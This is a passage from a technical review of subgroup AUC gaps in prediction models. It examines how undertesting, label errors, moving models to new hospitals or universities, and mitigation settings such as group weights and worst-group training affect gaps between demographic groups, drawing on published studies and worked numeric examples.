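The gap widens with rotation and with missing tests, and this time the undertested group has the lower AUC. Even when the testing threshold is 5, rotation moves sick people of all risk levels below it, so doctors no longer miss only the mildest cases. When all ten features rotate by 180 degrees, the gap is 0.317 at every threshold, because nearly all the sick people in group b already fall below the lowest one. The paper's second theorem shows that the gap goes to zero with enough data if the testing boundary is parallel to the disease boundary within each group. The tables cover only models trained on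 recorded labels, so some of the gap's growth could come from a rotated rule being harder to learn.

### Can the model tell the groups apart?

The row for 0 degrees seems to contradict the result for identical groups, since the gap is 0.040 here and was 0.001 there with the same thresholds of 5 and 6.6. This is probably because the model in the rotation experiment was also given each person's group, as the theorem for that setting assumes. Group a's AUC stayed at 0.977 throughout, which suggests that the model learned the two groups more or less separately. If so, group b can't benefit from group a's correct labels, and at a threshold of 7 it has few positive labels of its own.

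Experiments on medical images support this explanation. Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative in the training data of several image datasets, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in datasets where a classifier identified the group with an AUC below 0.9. Where groups were easier to identify, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

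In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the second-highest density category and relabelled their images as not dense. Relabelling the Fujifilm group, which made up 2.7% of the data, cut its true positive rate from 0.923 to 0.750 and barely affected the other makers. When the relabelled group was instead a random third of the images, which no network could identify as a group, its rate fell only from 0.916 to 0.910.

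This is weaker evidence about AUC, which the study doesn't report by group. The false positive rate for Fujifilm also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013, so part of the change could be a uniform drop in scores, which would not change the AUC.

### How far the assumptions hold

The simulated problem is unusually easy because sick and healthy people are completely separated. Every sick person has at least a 5% chance of a positive label, while healthy people have none. In the experiment with a higher-risk group, a flexible enough model with unlimited data would therefore rank every sick person above every healthy one at any threshold. The gaps in that experiment arise because the model has only 2,000 training cases, and more data would eventually remove them. When the classes overlap, as in the example with risks of 20% and 60%, the model can still rank people in the wrong order however much data the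 developers collect.

Chang and colleagues also assume that tests are accurate. Their analysis still applies when an insensitive test misses diagnoses, which has the same effect as not testing, but it doesn't cover false positives because it assumes that healthy people are never recorded as positive.

The strict threshold rule is doubtful too, as doctors with the same information may decide differently. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) modeled both testing and disease as probabilistic, so that the classes overlap. Their training method, DCEM, repeatedly fills in each untested person's label with the model's current estimate of their risk, then refits the model to these estimates and the real test results. A penalty lowers the estimates for untested people, most strongly where doctors usually test similar people.

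In one group of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the population, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to get a test. Chang and Wiens varied the rule for the disease and compared three ways of training:

| Training method | Median AUC | Worst AUC | Worst ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested people count as negative | 0.657 | | |
| Tested people only | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.083 |
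| DCEM | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.060 |

DCEM's AUC was slightly lower in the typical case, but its results were much better in the worst case. At high testing rates, training only on tested people was enough, and at low rates no method closed the gap well. The team also simulated undertesting in the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had actually had a blood culture. DCEM's median AUC for predicting sepsis was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the original labels. That model had a larger ABROCA than many of the alternatives, so correct labels don't guarantee a small difference between groups.

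Both papers assume that the model has all the clinical information that drives testing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows what can happen when the model lacks some of it. Doctors may send a patient with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) for an invasive heart test because of symptoms that the model never receives. A normal ECG is then associated with disease among tested patients, although it isn't in the population. In the paper's simulation, 70% of sick people had a form of disease that the model's input couldn't reveal. As testing came to depend more on symptoms, the AUC among untested people fell to 0.38, which is worse than chance. Weighting by the true testing probabilities prevented this, but weighting by the model's inputs did not.

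In Schubert and colleagues' study of real records, three ECG models trained on tested patients had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting which of those patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among untested patients, their AUCs for serious heart events within 30 days were only 0.381 to 0.478. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the outcomes differ. But models trained elsewhere to detect heart attacks, which are easier to see on an ECG, reached 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events in these untested patients. The study did not compare demographic groups, but the same mechanism could create an AUC gap between groups if hidden disease or symptom-driven testing were more common in one of them.

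### Wrong labels in the evaluation data

Now keep the model fixed and suppose that only the evaluation labels are wrong. Let α be the share of a group's recorded positives who are really negative, and β the share of its recorded negatives who are really positive. Assume that within each true class, the errors are unrelated to the scores. A recorded pair then consists of a true positive and a true negative with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the model orders it correctly with probability A, the true AUC. With probability αβ both labels are wrong and the result is 1 − A. In all other pairs, both people belong to the same true class, so the result averages ½. Adding these up gives

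measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(A − ½)

Errors of this kind pull the measured AUC towards one half. Here two groups have the same true AUC, and 30% of each group is sick:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of sick people whom doctors miss | 10% | 50% |
| Share of recorded negatives who are sick (β) | 4% | 18% |
| Measured AUC | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The audit finds a gap of 0.04 that doesn't exist. Labeling errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true AUCs are 0.85 in group a and 0.80 in group b. If doctors miss 39% of sick people in group a but none in group b, both measured AUCs are 0.80.

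When a disease is rare, missed cases lower the measured AUC much less than healthy people labeled as sick do. In a group where 5% of people are sick and the true AUC is 0.80, the measured AUC is 0.79 if doctors miss half of the cases. If the records instead label 2% of healthy people as sick, those people make up over a quarter of the recorded positives, and the measured AUC is 0.72.

Missed cases are seldom random, however. In group a of the fourteen-case example, the positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the AUC is 0.79. If the records list the person at 0.4 as negative, the measured AUC rises to 0.90. If they list the person at 0.9 as negative, it falls to 0.55. The average over all three possible errors is 0.73, as the formula predicts. When doctors and the model rely on the same signs, the cases doctors miss are mostly those the model scores low, so the undertested group's measured AUC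 can be higher than its true AUC.

Errors shared by the training and evaluation data can hide how bad a model is. In the earlier example where testing reversed the order of risk, the model ranks people at 20% risk above those at 60%. Its AUC is 0.53 on the recorded labels but 0.29 on the true ones.

Label errors can also affect the cut-off developers choose. Stanley and colleagues mislabelled the largest group, Hologic images, which made up 89% of the data. The group's true positive rate was 0.898 with a cut-off chosen on correct labels, but 0.518 with one chosen on labels containing the same errors. The scores, and hence the AUC, were the same in both cases.

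Evaluating the model only on tested people avoids the false negatives, but those people may not represent everyone else. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding some randomness to the alerts that prompt testing, then weighting the results. In its simulations, this recovered the model's actual performance without assuming that the records contain everything that influences testing. Where random testing isn't possible, doctors can review a random sample of charts from each group to estimate α and β. If the label errors are unrelated to the scores, the auditor can recover the true AUC as ½ + (measured AUC − ½) / (1 − α − β), with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in α and β.

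## What happens to the gap when models move to new places and times

When models move to new places or times, AUC gaps between subgroups have grown in some cases and shrunk in others, often by no more than sampling error could explain. To measure the change, researchers need each group's AUC, with confidence intervals, in both the source and the target data. Many studies report group AUCs only for the target. Others report gaps in accuracy or error rates, which can widen while every group's AUC stays the same.

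### An opioid model among veterans

In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied a logistic regression trained on surgical patients at Stanford to patients of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). Like the Michigan models described earlier, it predicts opioid use after surgery, here defined as a new prescription 90 to 180 days later. The rate of this outcome was 15% among the Stanford patients and 34% among the veterans. Overall AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 at the VHA.

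The researchers describe AUC at Stanford as equal across groups. Among veterans they found these differences, all with p-values below 0.001:

| Groups compared | AUCs among veterans | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No opioid prescriptions in the year before surgery, or some | 0.68, 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Not Hispanic, or Hispanic | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Mild or severe other illnesses | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.02 |
| No depression, or depression | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.01 |

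Some of the four gaps that seem to have opened may have already existed at Stanford, where the test set had 8,301 patients, compared with 397,150 in the VHA sample. For a group that makes up a tenth of each sample, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives the gap a standard error of about 0.03 at Stanford and 0.003 among veterans, so a gap of 0.02 could have gone undetected at Stanford. The gap by earlier opioid use is the most likely to have grown.

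The team also repeated the test with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The gaps by sex and obesity were wider than with logistic regression, and the gaps by depression and ethnicity were narrower.

### When only the target AUCs are known

The Computational Barthel Index Tool predicts whether people will need help with nine daily activities, such as bathing and walking. Its developers used data on veterans, 97% of them men. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) applied it unchanged to 843,836 US nursing home residents, 60% of them women. The average AUC of one version, which uses mainly diagnoses and demographic details, fell from 0.795 to 0.693 for current dependency and from 0.725 to 0.592 for dependency a year ahead.

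Women's AUCs were close to men's, although women made up a much smaller share of the training data. For current dependency, the AUCs were 0.687 for women and 0.695 for men, and for dependency a year ahead they were 0.595 and 0.582. A second version of the model, which also uses an earlier assessment of the person's abilities, had year-ahead AUCs of 0.747 for women and 0.734 for men. AUC differed more by age, at 0.808 for people under 60 and 0.717 for those aged 80 or over.

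The paper's tables give group AUCs only for the nursing homes, so we can't tell from them whether any of these gaps grew. The figures after the ± signs are the spread across the nine activities, not confidence intervals. A small gap isn't necessarily good when the AUC is low. In the first version, the highest and lowest AUCs by race differed by 0.031 for current dependency but by only 0.013 a year ahead, when the model ranked people in every racial group little better than chance.

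The 2026 study *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tests an ECG model on the MIMIC-IV hospital records. The AUC was 0.801 for women and 0.778 for men, a gap of 0.023 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.031, implied by the published intervals). The gap between patients under 65 and those aged 80 or over was 0.041 (0.029 to 0.053).

*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* reports how a model that detects weak heart function on chest scans performed at a second medical centre. The subgroup pattern resembled the one at the first centre, with the highest AUCs in men (0.758) and in people aged 65 or over (0.752). That suggests the ranking of the groups held, but the highest AUCs alone don't show the size of the gaps.

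### Ten years of surgery

A model that stays in one place can still meet new data as time passes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines "fairness drift" as performance drifting differently in different groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. These were the AUC gaps at the start, with 95% intervals:

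| Outcome | Black minus White patients | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.048 (−0.005 to 0.094) | 0.023 (−0.218 to 0.122) |
| Readmission | 0.011 (−0.012 to 0.032) | −0.019 (−0.063 to 0.017) |
| Pneumonia | 0.016 (−0.022 to 0.055) | −0.047 (−0.141 to 0.035) |

All six intervals include zero. The interval for deaths among women is wide because the test set had only about 2,600 women, of whom fewer than 30 would be expected to die. A typical later quarter had about 3,700 operations on women, so a quarterly AUC gap would be nearly as uncertain.

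The main results on drift are for accuracy, specificity (the share of negatives that the model doesn't flag) and calibration, not AUC. The accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes, but the calibration gap between them narrowed for death and pneumonia over the same years. The accuracy gap between Black and White patients grew only for pneumonia.

None of this shows whether the AUC gaps changed. Death and pneumonia are so rare that accuracy is almost the same as specificity. If men's scores drift upwards, more healthy men cross the cut-off and the accuracy gap widens, even if the order of scores among men, and so their AUC, stays the same.

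The same caution applies to the updates that Davis and colleagues tested. When their system detected worsening calibration, it adjusted the scores of the whole population, which happened two to six times per model. These updates returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. But the system recalibrated the models without retraining them, and the simpler types of recalibration preserve the order of scores and therefore every within-group AUC. Only the most flexible type available to the system might change that order.

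### Twelve moves between four universities

The most complete figures on AUC come from education. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model at each of four US universities to predict whether first-year students would return the next autumn, then tested every model at every university. The study divided students into four groups by gender and by whether the university classed them as an underrepresented minority. The table shows the highest group AUC minus the lowest, with standard errors in brackets.

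| Tested at | Model from A | Model from B | Model from C | Model from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 (0.032) | 0.109 (0.034) | 0.143 (0.034) | 0.139 (0.036) |
| B | 0.356 (0.191) | 0.311 (0.096) | 0.241 (0.105) | 0.286 (0.117) |
| C | 0.187 (0.067) | 0.105 (0.075) | 0.121 (0.058) | 0.093 (0.071) |
| D | 0.492 (0.123) | 0.328 (0.109) | 0.344 (0.110) | 0.321 (0.112) |

Each column shows one model's gap at each site. The gap was larger than at the model's home site in seven of the twelve moves and smaller in five. Judging by the standard errors, only two of these changes have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The gap grew by 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60) when the model from A moved to D, and it shrank by 0.20 when the model from B moved to A, with an interval that ends just short of zero.

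The gap seems to depend more on the students a model is applied to than on where the model came from. Whichever model is used, the gap is between 0.11 and 0.14 at university A and above 0.3 at D. Some of the difference between universities may be due to chance, because only about 2% of first-year students leave D, and a highest-minus-lowest gap comes out too large when groups contain few cases of one outcome.

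Tested on the same students, the imported model had a larger gap than the local model in six cases and a smaller gap in the other six, with a median difference of 0.001. In three cases the imported model's overall AUC was significantly lower, by 0.06 to 0.09, but the gap grew in only one of them (the changes were −0.001, −0.016 and 0.066).

### Earlier studies of accuracy and error rates

Three earlier studies did much to raise the concern that fairness fails to transfer, but none measured an AUC gap. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 14 features. They trained a model at each of ten US hospitals and tested it at the others. The median change in overall AUC was −0.018 (interquartile range −0.065 to 0.032).

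To compare groups, the team measured the false negative rate, which here is the share of deaths that the model fails to flag. One group was African American, Hispanic and Asian patients combined, and the other was everyone else. At the test hospitals, the median absolute gap was 9 percentage points, and either group could have the higher rate. When the team pooled hospitals into four regions, the median was 4 points. Moving a model from one region to another changed the gap by between -33% and +65%.

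Chance probably contributes a good deal to these gaps. One hospital had only 74 patients in the minority group, and at the death rates typical of these hospitals, three to seven of them would have died. The regional tests used 5,000 stays each instead of 1,631, and the larger samples alone would shrink an absolute gap caused by noise.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined two models. The first predicts the three most likely skin conditions from photographs, and its prediction counts as accurate if the right condition is among them. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1 percentage point on US patients and 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

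The second model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The team trained it on data from a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on data from the same hospital's heart units. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the heart units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7 points.

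In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models on images from Boston and tested them on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured gaps between demographic groups in the errors that leave sick people undiagnosed. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, they checked whether models with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere.

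A model's subgroup gap in Boston sometimes predicted its gap elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the two gaps was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 correlations, five were negative and three were weakly positive. Overall AUC in Boston was a much more reliable predictor of overall AUC elsewhere.

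Davis and colleagues later followed their models for ten years, but neither they nor the opioid and nursing home studies tested for the causes of the changes the way the earlier studies did.

### Finding the cause

The simplest attribution is arithmetic. Yang and colleagues split the target gap between groups 1 and 2 into three parts:

target gap = source gap + change in group 1 − change in group 2

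One of their models, trained on Stanford X-rays, identifies healthy patients, so its false positives are sick people it labels healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The change in an AUC gap can be split by group in the same way, using the difference of differences from earlier. This split shows which group the move harmed more, but not why.

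Schrouff and colleagues tried to answer the second question with a series of tests:

1. Draw a graph of what causes what. In the skin task, age and sex influence the condition, and all three influence the photographs.
2. For each variable, weight the source and target cases so that its causes have the same distribution in both.
3. Test whether the variable still differs between source and target. If it does, the move has changed it directly.

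In the skin task, the Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 conditions differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition. In the intensive care task, age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments had changed, but the tests found no direct change in laboratory results, vital signs or the outcome.

These tests can show that a shift occurred, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the gap. For instance, the older population in Colombia can't by itself explain a wider gap between age groups, because changing each group's share of the population doesn't change performance within the group. It could contribute only if ages also shifted within the groups. The conclusions also depend on the assumed graph, and a test that finds no change may have had too few cases to detect one. The researchers note that their data didn't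 include the reason for admission, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the intensive care units.

Singh and colleagues had an algorithm infer the graph from the data. In that graph, a patient's hospital directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. Race was directly linked to nine features, four of which also varied between hospitals. The team concluded that clinical features relate to race differently between hospitals, and that this leads to unequal errors. This is plausible, but they did not test whether adjusting those features shrinks the gap. Larger shifts in the data correlated only weakly with larger losses of AUC.

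Changes in labelling are easily mistaken for changes in patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) notes that two X-ray datasets, both also used by Yang and colleagues, had separate labelling procedures. A model moved between such datasets can seem to get worse for one group because radiologists or software recorded that group's diseases differently.

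### When prevalence gets the blame

Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute the lower AUC and wider gaps among veterans partly to the higher prevalence of long-term opioid use. As shown earlier, a change in prevalence alone can't alter any group's AUC, so something else must have changed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine shifts in the features.

Their retraining experiment also suggests that more than prevalence changed. If only prevalence had changed, the best possible ranking at Stanford would also be the best among veterans, with the same AUC. Retraining on veterans' data instead raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.82, well above the 0.74 at Stanford. Part of the increase may come from having about ten times as much training data, but the original model was trained on more than 30,000 patients, so it is unlikely to have fallen that far short of the best ranking. More likely,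 the veterans' features separate the two outcomes differently. This could happen if, for example, more of them were already taking opioids regularly before surgery.

In the nursing home and opioid studies, the size of the change in prevalence was a poor guide to the loss of AUC. In the nursing home study, the share of assessments showing dependency was within 10 percentage points of its level among veterans for each of the nine activities, yet the first version's average AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.17. In the opioid study, prevalence rose by 20 percentage points and AUC fell by 0.04.

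Yang and colleagues tested the role of prevalence by rebalancing a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same disease prevalence. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. The reductions may not be due to prevalence, which doesn't affect error rates at a fixed cut-off. Rebalancing also gave each racial group the same mix of ages, which could have changed the groups' error rates.

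### The studies side by side

Brackets in this table contain 95% intervals. Gaps in accuracy and error rates are in percentage points.

| Study and move | Measure and groups | Source gap | Target gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, A to D | AUC, sex and minority status | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.73) | Grew |
| Same, B to A | AUC, same groups | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.50) | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.18) | Shrank |
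| Same, ten other moves | AUC, same groups | 0.12 to 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.36 | No clear change |
| Naderalvojoud and colleagues | AUC, earlier opioid use | Described as equal | 0.05 | Probably grew |
| Ngana and colleagues | AUC, sex | No figure | About 0.01 | Unknown |
| Davis and colleagues | AUC, race and sex | −0.05 to 0.05, all intervals include 0 | Trends given for other measures | Unknown |
| Schrouff and colleagues, skin | Accuracy, age | 1 | 13 | Grew |
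| Same, intensive care | Accuracy, age | About 7 | About 7 | Partly reversed |
| Same, intensive care | Accuracy, sex | 1 | 2.7 | Grew |
| Yang and colleagues, one model | False positives, sex | 0.1 | 3.2 | Grew |
| Singh and colleagues, regions | False negatives, race | Varied | Median 4 | Fell by up to 33% or rose by up to 65% |

Most of the gaps that clearly grow are in accuracy or error rates, which can change for reasons that don't affect AUC. For instance, a model's accuracy on skin conditions falls for a group if its members have more of the conditions that are hard to classify.

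The choice of examples also makes gaps seem more likely to grow. Schrouff and colleagues presented their two models because fairness had failed to transfer. An absolute gap of 0.1 or 1 percentage point has little room to shrink, so models that look fair at the source will tend to look less fair elsewhere, even if only by chance. In the university data, where the team reported every move, large initial gaps tended to shrink and small ones tended to grow.

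Selection can also work in the other direction, because researchers who present a new tool have a reason to stress that it holds up. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in an outside cohort, across models trained on different racial mixes. That range could include a racial gap of almost 0.1.

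It is hard to correct for any of this when papers don't report confidence intervals. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not how much they would vary with different patients. Intervals matter most for the smallest groups, where gaps are most likely to look large.

The evidence is also narrow. All but one of these studies are medical, and three involve US veterans, most of whom are men. The census experiments described earlier measured overall accuracy after a model was moved to a new place or time, and the comparison of credit scores between minority and other mortgage applicants involved no such move, so neither shows how moving a model affects AUC gaps in those fields.

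## How mitigation settings change the gap

Most methods for reducing an AUC gap have a mitigation parameter, such as a group weight, that controls how strongly the method favours equality. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks examples, so a method can change a group's AUC only if it reorders positives relative to negatives within that group, which some popular methods never do.

| Method | What the developer sets | Within-group AUC | Cross-group AUC |
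|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | The cut-offs | Fixed | Fixed |
| Increasing transformation of one group's scores | The transformation | Fixed | Can change |
| Group weights or resampling | Weight p on group b | Can change | Can change |
| Penalty on the gap | Coefficient λ | Can change | Can change |
| Worst-group training | Step size η for the weights | Can change | Can change |
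| Separate models | Which groups get their own model | Can change | Can change |
| Added features | Number of features | Can change | Can change |
| Added data | Source and amount | Can change | Can change |

### Moving scores without reordering them

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the xAUC disparity by adjusting one group's scores after training. It ranks each group by score, then gives people in the disadvantaged group the scores of people at the same rank in the other group. The parameter λ is the share of the disadvantaged group whose scores change, starting with the highest scores.

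In the fourteen-case example, group b is the disadvantaged one because its positives do worse against a's negatives than the reverse. If the two cases in b that tie at 0.5 stay tied, the method gives these results:

| Scores adjusted in group b | AUC(b) | xAUC(a, b) | xAUC(b, a) | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.792 | 0.667 | 0.719 |
| Top two of seven | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
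| All | 0.625 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 |

The xAUC disparity falls from 0.125 to zero, while the AUC gap stays at 0.167. The adjustment can change the order within group b by lowering the top scores below scores it leaves unchanged. If group b is the larger group, the adjustment can also give several of its members the same score.

On four datasets, the method generally traded off pooled AUC against xAUC disparity as well as or better than three other ways of adjusting scores. This is useful when both groups are ranked in one list, but closing a gap in within-group AUC requires changing the ranking within a group.

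### Objectives and their parameters

The simplest way to change the ranking is to weight the groups during training. If L(g) is the average training loss in group g, the model minimizes

(1 − p) L(a) + p L(b)

Ordinary training sets p to group b's share of the data. Resampling the groups so that they appear equally often is the same as setting p to 0.5.

A gap penalty adds the disparity to the objective directly:

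1 − AUC_pooled + λ |AUC(a) − AUC(b)|

Training methods usually need an objective that changes smoothly with the model, but a pair's result in the AUC jumps from 0 to 1. Developers therefore replace that result with a smooth function of the difference between the pair's two scores, so training minimizes only an approximation of the gap.

Wu and colleagues instead maximize the pooled AUC under the constraint that no within-group or cross-group AUC exceeds it. Because the pooled AUC is a weighted average of these AUCs, the constraint holds only if they are all equal. A robust version requires the constraint to hold for every distribution of pairs within a total variation distance γ of the one given by the recorded group labels. When the researchers flipped up to half of the group labels in the training data, existing methods left larger differences between group AUCs and the pooled AUC.

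Worst-group training minimizes the largest group loss instead of an average. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to ranking by maximizing the lowest of four AUCs, two within-group and two cross-group. They include both kinds because the two within-group AUCs can equal each other, and the two cross-group AUCs can equal each other, while a gap remains between the kinds. If both within-group AUCs are 0.80 and both cross-group AUCs are 0.60, a qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman 80% of the time but an unqualified man only 60% of the time.

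The algorithm gives each of the four kinds of pair a weight. After each batch of training data, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two kinds start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.1 on every batch, then with η = 1 the first has 7.4 times the weight of the second after ten batches. A larger η increases the weight on the worst pairs faster, but it also makes the weights more sensitive to noise in small groups.

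Other penalties target a related quantity instead of the AUC gap itself. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) penalizes differences between groups in the average prediction for positives and in the average prediction for negatives. Adding 0.2 to every score in one group raises this penalty without changing the AUC gap. Two groups can also have the same averages but different spreads, which gives an AUC gap and no penalty. The study also uses adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict each patient's group from the model's internal features, and the model is trained to make that prediction less accurate. This can remove useful information as well as shortcuts. For instance, fluid around the lungs is more common in older patients, so a model whose features don't encode age may diagnose it less accurately.

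### Turning the shared rule

The rotation example shows how a group weight affects the gap. As before, the class means are 2 apart in both groups, and the best separating direction for group b is at an angle φ to the one for group a. Suppose the model scores everyone along the weighted average of the two directions, with weight p on group b. A model fitted with the same weights would usually have a slightly different direction, but it would also turn from a's towards b's as p rises. Each cell gives the gap, followed by AUC(a) and AUC(b).

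| Weight p | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 (0.921, 0.890) | 0.16 (0.921, 0.760) | 0.42 (0.921, 0.500) |
| 0.1 | 0.03 (0.921, 0.896) | 0.13 (0.920, 0.793) | 0.36 (0.920, 0.562) |
| 0.3 | 0.01 (0.919, 0.906) | 0.06 (0.912, 0.849) | 0.19 (0.903, 0.711) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0.914, 0.914) | 0 (0.890, 0.890) | 0 (0.841, 0.841) |
| 0.7 | −0.01 (0.906, 0.919) | −0.06 (0.849, 0.912) | −0.19 (0.711, 0.903) |

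The first increases in p raise group b's AUC with little loss to group a. At 60 degrees, raising p from 0 to 0.3 increases group b's AUC by 0.09 and lowers group a's by 0.01. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 adds another 0.04 for group b and lowers group a's AUC by another 0.02. Above 0.5, the gap reverses, and group a loses more than group b gains. Separate models would avoid this loss and keep both AUCs at 0.921, if the smaller group has enough cases to train one.

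### Levelling down

In this example, group b gains more than group a loses as p rises to 0.5. A gap can also close because the better-ranked group gets worse and neither group gains, which is called levelling down.

When one group has weaker features, a shared rule can narrow the gap only by lowering AUC. Suppose the first test alone separates the classes in both groups, but group b's class means are only 1 apart. The highest possible AUCs are then 0.921 for group a and 0.760 for group b. The developers choose the direction that maximizes the average of the two AUCs minus λ times the gap. The penalty doesn't change their choice until λ reaches about 2.1. Above that, the best choice switches to the second test, which is useless in both groups, and both AUCs fall to 0.5. Wu and colleagues warn of the same outcome when developers enforce equality without also maximizing AUC.

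Worst-group training would leave the rule alone here, since turning it would lower group b's AUC. The gap would stay at 0.16, but nobody would lose. That approach can still be expensive for the other group. Suppose group b's class means are 1 apart and also rotated by 60 degrees:

| Direction of the shared rule | AUC(a) | AUC(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Group a's best direction | 0.921 | 0.638 |
| Halfway | 0.890 | 0.730 |
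| Group b's best direction | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Worst-group training selects the last row, where all four within-group and cross-group AUCs are equal. Compared with the halfway rule, group b gains 0.03 in AUC and group a loses 0.13. Whether that is fair depends on how the model is used, and the developers can only consider this if they look at both columns.

Franco and colleagues check for levelling down with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance they accept. A setting passes if the AUC gap falls and the pooled AUC drops by no more than 0.02. They compared four kinds of classifier, two of them simulated quantum models, each with three mitigation settings. The tasks were recognizing malignant skin lesions, with patients grouped by skin type, and fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age. The gap fell in 17 of the 24 combinations of task, classifier and setting,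 and 14 of those passed.

One of the three that failed had the smallest gap in the study. Adversarial training cut the gap between skin types from 0.159 to 0.011 in one of the quantum models, but pooled AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.695. Before mitigation, the AUC was 0.840 for the lightest skin types and 0.681 for the darkest. Since the AUCs for all groups ended up within 0.011 of each other, the AUC for the lightest skin types probably fell by more than 0.1. The best result on the same task came from the other quantum model with both kinds of mitigation, where the gap fell from 0.229 to 0.083 and pooled AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.808.

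The 14 passes are weak evidence that mitigation was harmless. The rule limits only the loss in pooled AUC, which a small group's own AUC hardly affects. The researchers calculated group AUCs only for the models without mitigation, and they name calculating them for the mitigated models as the most important extension of their work. They say the margin is no smaller than the variation between training runs, but the standard deviations they report for AUC are 0.03 to 0.055.

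A stricter test applies the margin to each group's confidence interval rather than to a point estimate. Group g passes if the lower end of the interval for AUC_new(g) − AUC_old(g) is above −0.02. Both models score the same people, so the interval should use paired differences. If the change has a standard error of 0.02, a group would have to improve by about 0.02 to pass, so a small group needs either more test cases or a wider margin. The developers should choose the margin in advance, based on how much harm a loss of that size would do.

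### Using the right groups

Most of these methods need the developer to choose which groups to weight. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the groups that show the disparity often fails. They built four datasets in which a shortcut matched the label in 87.5% of the training cases. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the label was fluid around the lungs, and the two matched in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, the shortcut was unrelated to the label. The table gives average results for resampling and worst-group training, where "compared groups" are those with different shortcut strengths, such as the sexes.

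| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse compared group | Accuracy gap between compared groups |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Compared groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Compared groups and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Compared groups, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

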